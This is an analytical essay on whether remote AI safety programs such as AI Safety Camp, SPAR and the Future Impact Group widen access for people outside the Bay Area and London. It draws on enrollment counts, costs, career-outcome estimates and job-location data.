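# Do Virtual Programs Widen Geographic Access to AI Safety Careers?

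## The programs and the claim that they widen access

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people run experiments on how models behave or what goes on inside them. Others draft policy, help AI developers guard against theft, or study how AI will affect the economy. Most of the paid jobs are in a few hubs, which are areas where many AI safety organizations and events are close together. The main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

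A virtual program is a training or research program whose participants work together online, usually part-time, without having to move. AI Safety Camp (AISC), SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and the Future Impact Group (FIG) all work this way. The argument for these programs is that they are open to people who cannot move to a hub, including people in the Global South, a loose label for the lower-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. Discussions of this argument often fail to separate who can take part in a program from who ends up with a career. Even if a program enrolled people from fifty countries, it could turn out that only those living near Berkeley found jobs.

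### How people enter the field

Newcomers commonly start with an introductory course, try a supervised project in a research program, take a full-time fellowship and then look for a job. Many people skip or repeat a stage. In 2023, BASIS, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, reported that introductory courses had spread widely among university groups, but that students who had finished one had no similarly common next step.

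Many fellowships require fellows to attend in person. Cambridge ERA:AI pays its fellows for ten weeks in Cambridge, England, from January to March 2027. LASR Labs runs a 13-week, full-time program in London. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, funds five-month stays there through its Astra Fellowship, according to *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a partial exception. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* has a remote track and a stipend (money for living costs) of at least $18,000 for three months. Even remote fellows must spend the first twelve days at an event in Washington, D.C. IAPS helps pay for travel but cannot issue visas.

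Living near a hub helps because people hear about work and get recommended for it through other people. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), most advice on getting into frontier AI assumes the reader is already a doctoral student or lab intern, or has a referral. The map is a directory of entry routes for everyone else. Fellows at GovAI, an AI governance research center, spend part of their time "forging connections with researchers and practitioners", according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

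AISC itself began this way. Its co-founder Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 to look for people to do research with. Tom McGrath overheard her describing the idea at a funder's open office hour, and she later met Remmelt Ellen while couchsurfing. After these London meetings, two more organizers found the project through a Facebook group, so being in London was not the only way to join.

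### Three programs

The first camp met in April 2018 in Las Palmas, Gran Canaria, which the organizers chose partly because it was cheap. Participants proposed research topics, formed teams around the most popular ones, prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together in person for ten days. The next two camps met near Prague and in Madrid. None of these places is a hub, and even before AISC went online, participants only had to make a short trip and did not have to relocate.

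AI Safety Camp planned its 2020 edition as another in-person event, in Toronto, with room and board covered. The *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* for April 2020 lists the event as cancelled because of the pandemic and describes its organizers as "doing their best putting together a virtual camp". Wider access was therefore at first a side effect of the pandemic. According to AI Safety Camp's own record, the following edition spread the work over four months online, and every later one up to 2025 was also virtual, except for a ten-day, invitation-only camp near Prague in October 2022 with about a dozen people.

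AISC now works through project leads. Someone with research experience proposes a project, the organizers help improve the plan, and the lead of an accepted project reads the applications, holds interviews and picks a team. Applicants can choose particular projects or fill in one general form for all of them, according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*.

SPAR started on a campus. In spring 2023 BASIS brought together 38 participants and 12 researchers. It had recruited the researchers mainly around Berkeley and San Francisco. People outside Berkeley could apply to participate, but mentors saw the Berkeley students' applications first. They accepted 17 of 34 applicants from Berkeley (50 percent) and 21 of 62 from elsewhere (34 percent). BASIS acknowledged the advantage and planned to give all applicants the same deadline in later rounds. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford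 then ran the program jointly and, according to SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, matched "students around the world" with advisors. Kairos, a San Francisco nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, took over with the round that began in February 2025, as SPAR announced at the time.

SPAR mentors now propose projects and choose their own mentees. A mentor who likes none of the applicants can drop the project. Each round ends with a Demo Day, an online mini-conference where mentees present their work to staff of AI safety organizations. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) advertised the program's largest round yet, with more than 130 projects. Kairos (2026) warned in *Kairos's Quick takes* that it would likely be the only round until the fall, which meant a long wait for anyone who missed the January deadline.

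FIG has been remote-first since Suryansh Mehta set it up in 2023. He now runs it with Luke Dawes, a former Australian diplomat, and they write in *Our Vision for FIG* that it concentrates on AI policy and on philosophy relevant to AI safety. People apply for specific projects, and both FIG and the project lead interview them. FIG calls those who join research associates or fellows. A remote-first program can still hold some events in person. FIG's Research Residency in spring 2024 was apparently in person, since its website has a photograph of a project lead watching a presentation there.

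The table sets out the terms for participants, drawn mainly from AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship*.

| | AISC | SPAR | FIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | three months | three months, with an option to extend | 12 weeks |
| Hours a week | 10 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 10 (spring 2025) |
| Who chooses participants | project lead | mentor | FIG and project lead |
| Pay | small stipends when donors fund them | none, by its earlier website | no stipend listed |

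FIG's weekly hours seem to be rising. The minimum is 8 in the listing for the *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* and about 10 for the *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, a 2026 round in which participants write policy reports with the computer scientist. The difference may reflect the particular projects, but if it is a trend, fewer people with full-time jobs will be able to take part.

These programs offer participants little money. SPAR offers projects up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing, but not for living costs. In its 2025 appeal to donors, AI Safety Camp set stipends at $1,500 for a project lead and $1,000 for a team member, with priority going first to leads, then to team members in low-income countries. When it recruited leads for the 2026 camp, it had no stipend money and said that any late grant would go only to participants in low-income countries. By contrast, the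 philanthropic adviser Longview Philanthropy, in collaboration with FIG, offers remote, fully funded fellowships on AI sentience, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Digital Minds Career Development Fellowships 2026* (2026).

### The argument for access

Mehta and Dawes state the premise most directly. They write that people who want to work on urgent global problems mostly find full-time jobs that require them to be in one of a few cities, and that many talented would-be researchers are looking for a way in. They give this as the reason for a part-time, remote-first program. They don't say how many roles or cities they mean, and their claim covers every cause they consider pressing, not only AI safety. It does fit the fellowships in Cambridge, London and Berkeley.

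The argument is that virtual programs widen access by removing barriers to taking part. Participants don't need a visa or housing in an expensive city, and they can keep their job or stay in their degree course. The hours are also flexible. SPAR describes its range of 5 to 20 hours a week as "accessible for those balancing school or work". Organizers don't have to pay for a venue or flights, so the same budget can fund more places. AISC told donors in 2025 that $40,000, on top of leftover funds, would pay for an edition of 25 projects.

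In its appeal for the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp (AISC) says it has been "expanding the field's geographic and demographic reach" by hosting researchers outside the Bay Area and London, and it names India as one place its newcomers come from. It also says the field benefits because people from other countries and other professions, such as law and hardware design, end up working on neglected lines of research. AISC thinks a field still unsure of its foundations needs that variety.

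Both organizations also point to their participants' careers. Future Impact Group (FIG) reports that alumni have received offers from OpenAI, the British government's AI policy team and GovAI, and that past participants credit it with lasting professional networks. FIG's case rests on its stated aims and selected alumni examples. These examples come without the total number of participants or the countries they lived in, so they cannot show how often the program works or for whom.

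They also don't show the program's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what the same person would have done without it. A selection effect is a difference in results that comes from who was admitted, or who answered a survey, rather than from the program. For example, someone a Google DeepMind researcher selects from a pile of applications may have been on course for such an offer anyway. Ariel Gil, an AISC alumnus whose AI Standards Lab grew out of a camp project, does address this in a testimonial for the 2025 appeal. Gil guesses that without the camp, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later. This is the right kind of estimate, but it is one person's guess in a fundraising document.

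### Five steps of access

"Access" covers a series of hurdles, and a program can lower one without touching the next.

1. **Applying.** The person hears of the program, meets its formal conditions and could afford to accept a place.
2. **Being admitted.** A lead or mentor chooses this person over others.
3. **Finishing.** The participant keeps the work up until the end.
4. **Gaining contacts.** The wider term is integration: how far a participant gains the contacts, referrals, collaborators and knowledge of norms through which people find the field's jobs.
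5. **Getting paid work.** Career conversion is a participant's move into sustained AI safety work after a program. Studies measure it in different ways, so a conversion rate means little until one knows what it counts.

Grace is an invented applicant, but the program terms she faces are real. She is a software developer in Kampala, Uganda, with a full-time job and relatives who depend on her salary.

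The remote format helps her most at the first step. For ten weeks in Cambridge, she would need a British visa and would probably have to quit her job, neither of which SPAR requires. SPAR accepts professionals as well as students and does not insist on research experience.

Admission is competitive. In SPAR's fall 2025 round, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place on any project, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to between six and ten, though the second group may also have been better prepared or keener. The most popular project drew 249 applications. A program open to the whole world draws more applicants, and mentors still look for specific skills, which are easier to pick up at a well-resourced university. Garg, who surveyed the projects on offer at four fellowships, including SPAR and AISC, in *AI safety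 research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes several months of applying for short-term AI safety research posts as mostly unsuccessful so far.

Suppose Grace gets in, with a mentor in San Francisco. A team meeting at ten in the morning there in February is at nine in the evening in Kampala, after her working day, and the project takes perhaps ten hours a week. Keeping her salaried job makes it possible for her to finish, but it also makes her tired. An AISC stipend, if one is offered that year, would come to about $8 an hour for 130 hours of work. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives priority to people in low- and middle-income countries because "a little money goes a long way" for them.

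By May she knows a mentor and a few teammates she did not know in January, and some people from AI safety organizations have seen her present. SPAR also arranges virtual coffee chats and in-person meetups, though the meetups are useful to her only if one happens nearby. She has not spent informal time with anyone in person. If the job she then wants is in a London office, she still needs to get a visa and move, so the program has only postponed those steps.

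Critics of the virtual format can accept everything it does for Grace at the first step and still argue that what limits entry to the field is trust. An employer with hundreds of capable applicants hires the one a colleague has worked beside and will vouch for. That kind of trust grows out of daily contact, unplanned conversation and being around when a project suddenly needs help, and an hour a week on a screen produces little of it. On this view, the format least equips the people it lets in, because someone in Kampala, unlike someone in Berkeley, can't make up the missing contact at the next local event. The annual report lists more countries, but the list of people hired barely changes. Meanwhile, participants who can least spare the time have given a hundred or more hours, mostly unpaid, and some have passed up a local career or a funded fellowship abroad for a job that was never likely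 to come. If all this is right, a donor who cares about geographic access should bring fewer people to a hub for several months and pay for their visas and rent.

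## Enrollment records: where participants come from and what taking part costs

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is the only one of the three programs with a public count of applicants, participants and costs going back to its first edition. The table uses AISC's own record. From the eighth edition on, the participant counts include team members but not project leads.

| Edition | Format | Applicants | Accepted | Joined | Cost per participant |
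| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2018) | in person, Gran Canaria | 31 | 27 | 20 | €579 |
| 2 (2018) | in person, near Prague | 57 | 37 | 27 | €547 |
| 3 (2019) | in person, Madrid | 69 | 40 | 28 | €750 |
| 4 (2020) | online | 36 | 32 | 24 | $465 |
| 5 (2021) | online | 39 | 23 | 22 | $463 |
| 6 (2022) | online | 229 | 49 | 45 | $67 |
| 7 (2022) | in person, near Prague | invitation only | 12 | 11 | about $2,000 |
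| 8 (2023) | online | 219 | 81 | 65 | $383 |
| 9 (2024) | online | 240 | 156 | 122 | $770 |
| 10 (2025) | online | 418 | 173 | 156 | no final figure |

The cost column covers mostly hosting for the in-person camps, which lasted about ten days, and nearly all stipends for the ninth edition. In that edition, AISC paid participants $93,600 and spent only $160 on running the camp, all of it on a video-meeting subscription. The $160 excludes the organizers' labor. In its appeal to donors for the next edition, AISC said the organizers had received no income for running the ninth.

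A virtual program with paid staff costs more. For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp budgeted $30,500 for each of two organizers, enough to host 25 projects. If teams were as large as in the tenth edition, about five people each, that is roughly $490 per team member before any stipend. This is still cheap, but not far below what the first two in-person camps cost. Those camps were short stays in inexpensive places, so their costs don't show how much it would cost to house someone in London or Berkeley for three months.

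### Did going online cause the growth?

The timing of the increase in applications doesn't match the move to a virtual format. Applications fell from 69 for the Madrid camp to 36 and 39 for the first two virtual editions. Some of the 36 may have applied expecting to travel to Toronto, before the pandemic ruled that out, but AISC planned the fifth edition as a virtual one and still received only 39. Applications jumped to 229 a year later, with the format unchanged. By then, AISC had mentors pick the research topics, which participants had previously generated themselves.

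Interest in AI safety has also grown for reasons unrelated to program format. SPAR was already remote when its applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 within six months, according to Kairos (2026). Many of the new applicants told Kairos that recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had caught their attention.

The online format probably raised the number of people AISC could take. Eight organizers ran the Madrid camp for 28 participants, while two ran the ninth edition for 122. Project leads also contributed, because they have recruited and managed their own teams since the eighth edition. Between the sixth and ninth editions, applications rose only from 229 to 240, but the acceptance rate rose from 21 to 65 percent and the number of people joining nearly tripled.

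People also seem more likely to take up a place when they don't have to travel. Of the 104 people AISC accepted for its camps in 2018 and 2019, 75 came (72 percent). Across the six virtual editions, 434 of 514 joined (84 percent). This comparison is the closest AISC's numbers come to direct evidence for the access argument, because everyone in it had applied and been accepted. But the rate varied from 75 to 96 percent between virtual editions, and AISC doesn't give people's reasons for not taking part.

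### Which countries participants live in

None of the three programs publishes a breakdown of its participants by country, region or university, apart from the split between Berkeley students and everyone else in SPAR's first round. AISC's record has no column for country, and FIG does not publish a participant total.

The project list for the tenth camp (AI Safety Camp, 2025) gives names and research summaries but no locations, with a few accidental exceptions. One team split into an American and a European group. Another handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, so at least some members of this virtual program must have been living in or near a hub.

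AI Safety Camp's stipend budget allows a rough estimate of the share of team members who lived in low-income countries. For its tenth edition, the camp budgeted at most $28,000 for team members in those countries and $78,000 for all others. At $1,000 each plus a 9 percent fee, that is about 26 people and 72 people. The camp offers stipends only to participants who indicate that the money would help their work, which suggests that about 98 of the 156 team members did so. If everyone in a low-income country asked for a stipend, about 17 percent of the team members lived in one. If the people who didn't ask were a similar mix to those who did, the share was about 26 percent.

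This estimate could be far off, because both sums are upper limits and AISC doesn't list the countries it counts as low-income. Still, a couple of dozen people in one edition is more than a token number.

The only figure available for SPAR comes from Kairos, which reports that the fall 2025 round had 309 mentees across 55 countries. The program may be very international, but a count of countries shows little about where most mentees live. If 54 of the countries had one mentee each, the other 255 mentees, or 83 percent of the round, could all live in the United States. An even spread would put five or six in each country. The real distribution is surely somewhere in between, and Kairos could settle the question by publishing the number of mentees in each country.

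Kairos also runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives funding and mentorship to organizers of university AI safety groups. Pathfinder's fall 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. SPAR's higher count of 55 countries is not clear evidence that the remote research program has wider reach, because SPAR is almost five times as large and a larger group will usually include more countries.

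Size doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Even in the most lopsided case, with 255 SPAR mentees in one country, a random sample of 65 mentees would come from about 12 countries on average. Any more even distribution would give a higher number. So SPAR's mentees are at least slightly more dispersed than Pathfinder's fellows, and possibly far more.

It is hard to draw conclusions from comparing SPAR with Pathfinder because they recruit different people. Pathfinder looks for people who organize student groups, and those groups exist where enough students already care about AI safety. SPAR also takes professionals, and people with no local group can apply. Pathfinder also supports people at their own universities and doesn't require them to move to a hub, so comparing SPAR with it doesn't show how virtual programs differ from in-person ones. A fair test would compare SPAR with a residential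 fellowship of similar selectivity, using the countries where participants lived before they applied.

### A before-and-after test from scientific conferences

No AI safety program has run the same round both in person and online, but many scientific conferences came close in 2020, when they moved their annual meetings online. In *Conference demographics and footprint changed by virtual platforms*, Skiles, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied three of these meetings: ICLR in machine learning, AAS in astronomy and NAMS in membrane science. They compared 2020 registrations with the average for earlier in-person meetings, going back two years for ICLR and four or five for the others.

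Moving ICLR online in 2020 cut the average attendee's cost from about $2,800 for travel, lodging, food and registration to $74. Attending in person had cost African attendees an average of 158 percent of their countries' annual GDP per person, compared with 3.5 percent for Americans.

| Conference | Attendees, in person → online | Countries | Attendees from Africa | Attendees from Asia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
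| ICLR | 2,285 → 4,980 | 45 → 86 | 8 → 144 | 258 → 844 |
| AAS | 709 → 1,399 | 19 → 36 | 1 → 2 | 11 → 32 |
| NAMS | 450 → 635 | 23 → 23 | 1 → 0 | 43 → 16 |

The effect at ICLR was large, although African researchers still made up only 3 percent of the online audience. Attendance at NAMS grew by 41 percent, but the number of countries represented did not rise, and the number of Asian attendees fell by more than half. Scheduling probably explains the difference. ICLR posted recorded talks and held question sessions at several times of day to suit different regions. NAMS broadcast live talks in the middle of the American day, when it was around midnight or later in much of Asia.

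The design can't isolate the effect of the virtual format. The pandemic had closed laboratories and freed people's schedules. ICLR was already growing quickly, from 1,985 attendees in 2018 to 2,584 in 2019. Its organizers had planned the 2020 meeting for Ethiopia, which may have drawn African researchers who would have ignored another conference in North America. Still, it is hard to see how these factors could have multiplied African attendance by 18 without the fall in cost.

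As the finding about cost suggests, many more people from poorer countries will probably apply to a program like SPAR if they don't need a flight, hotel or visa. The finding is much less relevant to who gets in, because anyone who paid the fee could attend ICLR online, whereas the most popular SPAR mentors have to turn away nearly all of their applicants. A conference lasts a few days and people can watch recordings later, but a research team has to meet every week for three months, so NAMS is the better guide to how time zones will affect the team.

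### Barriers that remain

**Competition.** Kairos expected to accept "well over 500 mentees" from the 6,000 applications to SPAR's autumn 2026 round, or about one in twelve applicants if each application came from a different person, which Kairos doesn't specify. The residential research fellowship MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and takes around 120 fellows, or one in eighteen, according to MATS (2026). SPAR is becoming nearly as hard to enter as a program that requires people to move. AISC offered places to 41 percent of team applicants in 2025, which makes it far more open than either.

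Kairos thinks many of the additional applications to SPAR are of lower quality, which would mean a strong applicant's chances have fallen less than the totals suggest. Kairos has also had to automate much of its screening, and it is unclear whether that helps or hurts capable applicants from unfamiliar universities. Acceptance rates by country would help a lot in answering that question.

When stipend money is short, AI Safety Camp (AISC) favors participants from poorer countries, which is sensible, but the funding is unreliable. AISC paid $30,750 in stipends in 2023 and $93,600 in 2024, after which the fund was empty or close to it. The budget in AISC's appeal for its twelfth edition covers salaries, tools and computing but lists no stipends, though another AISC appeal sets aside part of a matching grant for participants in low-income countries. AISC did not pay the stipends it had promised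 for its October 2022 camp because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors to AI safety.

So people who need the money have to apply without knowing whether they will get it, and enrollment figures don't include those who are put off by this. Larger budgets don't necessarily fix the problem. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It plans to spend more on computing and staff for SPAR, including research managers to support less experienced mentors, but its announcement doesn't mention stipends for mentees.

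**Time zones.** The six-week Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp taught technical AI safety, with five weeks online and one in Helsinki. Tutke, the Finnish Center for Safe AI, ran it with a partner group for participants living anywhere from East Asia to the American West Coast. The organizers encouraged participants to program in pairs and offered to match them up, but pair programming happened only a few times. They name time zones as one main reason, along with different working speeds and a lack of early social events.

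The same bootcamp was mostly remote, but its organizers could not promise to pay for travel to the final week. They judged applicants' commitment partly by how willing they were to fly to Finland at their own expense, which is a much harder test for someone on a Ugandan salary than for someone on a German one. The schedule was less of a barrier, since roughly half the participants took a part-time track. The organizers think they would have missed very talented people by insisting on full-time study.

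**English and connectivity.** Limited English and poor internet access surely keep some people out of AISC, SPAR and FIG, but there are no figures on either. SPAR's mentors on policy projects value polished writing, and SPAR advises applicants to collect strong writing samples, which favors people educated in English. AISC's ninth edition ran on Slack, Google Docs and Zoom. Mainland China blocks Google Docs, and frequent power cuts make it hard to work with a team through weekly video calls. Participants' own hardware matters less where a program supplies remote computers, as the Finnish bootcamp did.

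**Dropout.** Of the 122 team members who started AISC's ninth edition, 14 (11 percent) left before the end. Some of them may have left because their project was canceled, as AISC canceled five projects during or after that edition. This dropout rate is low for remote training. The Finnish organizers aimed to lose no more than a third of their participants, a rate that people who had run similar programs called respectable, but the Finnish course took far more hours a week. The ninth edition is also the one in which AISC is known to have paid the most in stipends, and completion may be worse in years without them. SPAR and FIG publish no dropout figures, and AISC doesn't report where the 14 people lived or whether they had received any money.

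## Career tracking: how many participants get jobs, and where the jobs are

Nobody has published figures that track a virtual program's participants from application to employment by country. The few counts of alumni who went on to work in AI safety come mostly from the programs themselves or people close to them, and each uses a different definition of success.

### What became of AI Safety Camp's participants

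The most detailed count is a 2024 estimate by Arb Research, a research consultancy, of how many AI safety researchers would not have joined the field without AISC. Arb disclosed that AISC's organizers commissioned the work and that both of Arb's directors are AISC alumni. It also disclosed that a third person did the investigation independently, but that the directors and the organizers could comment before publication.

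Arb focused on camps 4 to 6, which were all virtual and long enough ago for careers to have developed. Of the 101 people whose publications it looked up, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or follow-on work from it. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who may have been heading that way anyway. That left eight people (7.9 percent of the 101) who had plausibly changed career. One of them went to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley.

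Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate is wide, at about 4 to 15 percent using the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small proportions. The figure of 101 is also in some doubt, since AISC's own record lists only 91 people joining those camps. Using 91 would raise the rate to 8.8 percent, a small change compared with the sampling error.

If a funder wanted to know about jobs, I would worry more about the measure, because a publication is only a proxy for a job. Counting publications misses people who went into policy, engineering or operations, and it includes anyone who wrote a single paper and went back to other work. There was also no comparison group. AISC turned down 200 applicants for those three camps, and looking up their publications too would have given at least a rough idea of how many people enter the field without AISC.

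Arb also surveyed alumni of all the camps, including the in-person ones, and got 24 replies. Four people, including a co-founder of Arb, thought AISC had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight thought it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with a strong opinion of a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also calculated a minimum rate of 1.6 percent (4 in 249), which assumes AISC was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply. Its final estimate was 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

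From this, Arb estimated that each new researcher costs roughly $12,000 to $30,000. The lower figure assumes that 100 participants cost $60,000 and 5 percent become researchers. The higher figure assumes that they cost $300,000 and 10 percent do. Combining the smaller budget with the higher rate gives $6,000, and combining the larger budget with the lower rate gives $60,000. The larger budget looks too high for a virtual camp. AISC budgeted roughly $490 per team member for its eleventh edition, which would put the cost at about $5,000 to $10,000 per researcher. Even the top of Arb's main range is well below the $53,000 a year that, according to Arb, the grantmaker Long-Term Future Fund typically paid people to build up their skills.

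So AISC may well be good value, but eight people are too few to show whether that depends on where participants live. Suppose 17 of the 101 lived in low-income countries, in line with the lower estimate for the tenth camp. Even if location made no difference, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of the eight came from that group. If participants in poorer countries converted at 4 percent and everyone else at 8 percent, a study would need about 550 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and AISC's first ten editions enrolled only about 520 people in total.

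### Virtual programs as a first step

SPAR is much larger, but its only placement figure also covers other Kairos programs. In September 2026, Kairos counted around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs, a figure it calls conservative. An AI agent searched for what past participants were currently doing, and staff checked each case by hand, including whether the employer met their fairly high bar for an AI safety organization.

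The 80 may include organizers of student groups and people who attended the in-person workshops, which Kairos considers especially good at getting people to switch to full-time work. Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 came from SPAR or how many participants there were in total. The fall 2025 rounds of SPAR and the Pathfinder Fellowship alone had 374 people, so the overall placement rate must be below 21 percent, and is probably far lower once other rounds are added. Some recent participants have also had little time to find a job.

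Kairos believes its programs were mainly responsible for a large fraction of these moves. It bases this on surveys taken before and after the programs, and on the fact that many of the people had no contact with other AI safety programs. It also thinks its most promising participants now take five to nine months to start doing useful work, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. It attributes this mostly to a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Leaving a job is much riskier for someone like Grace, whose relatives live on her salary.

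Many participants will not go straight into a job, and may instead use a virtual program to get into a more selective fellowship. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has some evidence of this. Clay reviewed 647 profiles of current participants and alumni of nine later-stage fellowships, mostly to see which other fellowships they had done. He found 13 people who had gone directly between SPAR and the residential fellowship MATS, and nine who had gone directly between AISC and MATS. These were MATS's two strongest links with other programs.

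The counts include moves in both directions, so some of the 22 may have done MATS first. Most probably didn't, because 33 of the 218 MATS fellows in the data had done another fellowship before it and only 15 had done one after. At most about a tenth of these MATS fellows have a direct link to one of the two virtual programs, so the programs are a route into MATS but not the usual one.

LinkedIn data probably undercount the people who took this route. Clay could only include what people chose to list, and he notes that they are less likely to mention junior or less competitive programs. Someone who has done MATS has little reason to keep listing a part-time online project. But the dataset includes only people who reached a later fellowship, leaving out SPAR mentees who applied to MATS repeatedly and gave up, so judging SPAR from these figures would tend to overstate its success.

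Clay also reports that about 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety, although he judged the cases quickly and without a formal definition. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, suggests that the true rate may be lower, particularly for short or remote programs. Applying the 80 percent figure to AISC, SPAR or FIG would be a mistake.

### An earlier online course

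BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, reports much higher numbers for an online course it ran in 2022. It offered places to 342 people, at a cost of about £440 per student. By its estimate, 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. In early 2024, using public profiles and a survey, it counted 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

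That is 36 percent, but most of the 105 additional people had already wanted to enter the field. BlueDot identified 20 who had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. Twenty out of 342 is 6 percent, close to Arb's figure for AISC, although BlueDot counted jobs and Arb counted publications. BlueDot says the course helped the other 85 find suitable roles sooner, a benefit that is much harder to measure.

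*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. BlueDot probably defines AI safety work more broadly, because under the same definition, alumni of this one course would have made up more than a tenth of the field. People finishing a program now face more competition. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's estimated size in 2025.

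### Where the jobs are

80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, keeps a list of organizations it recommends working for. In November 2026, 45 of them were listed under AI safety and policy, and 24 of those had a total of 248 openings listed. The list gives locations by organization, not by job, so the table gives a range for each location. The lower number counts openings at organizations listed only in that location, and the higher number counts openings at every organization listed there.

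| Location | Organizations (of 45) | Openings (of 248) | Share of openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US West Coast | 22 | 94 to 153 | 38 to 62% |
| UK | 11 | 49 to 68 | 20 to 27% |
| US East Coast | 15 | 15 to 46 | 6 to 19% |
| Europe outside the UK | 6 | 6 | 2% |
| Remote, worldwide | 16 | 15 to 52 | 6 to 21% |

The West Coast category includes places outside the Bay Area, and the UK category includes places outside London. The government listings include some biosecurity work. The location labels also contain mistakes. For example, ERA is in Cambridge but is listed under Europe outside the UK. None of the 45 organizations lists a location in Africa, Asia or Latin America, though this may partly reflect which organizations 80,000 Hours knows and recommends.

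Listings on another job board, AI Safety Careers, are also consistent with a remote share of a fifth or less. Its *Remote AI Safety Jobs* had 97 openings in May 2026, or 19 percent of the board's 504. But these remote jobs include hourly work such as tutoring AI models on legal questions, which is not what most people mean by an AI safety career.

The three big AI developers on the 80,000 Hours list, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, account for 95 of the 248 openings, and none of those 95 offers remote work. In an advertisement for a *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI asks for three days a week in the San Francisco office but not for any experience in safety or alignment.

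Remote work doesn't remove the advantage of living in a hub, either. Kairos is remote-first, but its junior generalist jobs pay $105,000 to $145,000 at the base rate and up to $200,000 in the Bay Area. Some of the difference will go on rent. The base salary would still be very high in Kampala, so a remote job like this could be worth more to Grace than a move.

Beginners have trouble finding jobs wherever they live. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) looked at 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations in June and classed only 6 percent as open to people early in their careers. Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out. A low placement rate among remote participants might therefore have little to do with geography. To find out, one would need to compare it with the rate for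 equally junior people in Berkeley.

### Who may hold them

Twelve of the 45 organizations on the 80,000 Hours list sponsor visas. They include the big AI developers, so they have 162 of the 248 openings (65 percent). Sponsorship may not cover every role, and a government may still refuse the visa.

This makes the case for virtual programs somewhat stronger than the remote share suggests. A virtual program lets people put off an expensive move to London until they have a job offer, a salary and a sponsor, instead of moving there for three months in the hope of finding a job. It does much less for people who can't move at all because of children, elderly parents or a partner's job, and the access argument is most often about them.

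Policy jobs have stricter limits. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people working on American policy will usually have to live in Washington, D.C., or spend a lot of time there, and those working on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels. Some public institutions also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. These limits matter most for FIG's policy fellows. A fellow in Nairobi who writes an excellent report on American export controls may be ineligible for a government job that the same report would help an American get.

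Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, found 386 public-sector roles among three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Most were in the United States and Britain, and 215 were at the UK AI Security Institute. A few were in the EU, Singapore and Australia.

Citizenship rules can also work in a participant's favor. A Brazilian has a better chance than an American of advising the Brazilian government, if it wants advice on AI safety. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian author, maps research, efforts to build the field and government preparedness across the region. Work like this could give virtual alumni careers at home, but a search limited to well-known AI safety employers would miss many of them.

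### The case for more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes another way to widen access, which is to open shared offices in more cities for new organizations, independent researchers and remote workers. Mid-career professionals would benefit most, since they find it harder to move than recent graduates do. They could meet people in the field locally and perhaps find a job without relocating. The essay also argues that concentrating the field in too few places encourages groupthink, and that the different priorities of the British and Bay Area communities lead to healthy debate.

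It raises four objections to its own proposal. The people capable of setting up a good hub have other valuable things to do, offices are expensive, and a city needs enough people to justify an office before it has the office that would attract them. Concentration may also be so useful that drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London would do net harm, even if it helped those who can't move.

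Virtual programs could help with the shortage of people, since their alumni are the obvious first users of a local office. But this requires several alumni in the same city, and SPAR's 309 mentees in 55 countries may be too scattered. The essay's examples of cities with technical talent but no hub are all in the United States and Canada. An office would be easier to start in Seattle than in Kampala, but a Seattle office would not help people in the Global South.

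### Outcomes by country

Arb, Kairos, Clay and BlueDot don't break down outcomes by the country where participants lived when they applied. Without that breakdown, enrollment from more countries isn't evidence that people from more countries are getting jobs. For example, a program might have 200 participants, 50 of them in low-income countries, and 16 who later find jobs. If location makes no difference, about four of the 16 will come from those countries. If employers hire only people they have met in Berkeley or London, there may be none. The program would report the same number of participants, countries and jobs in both cases.

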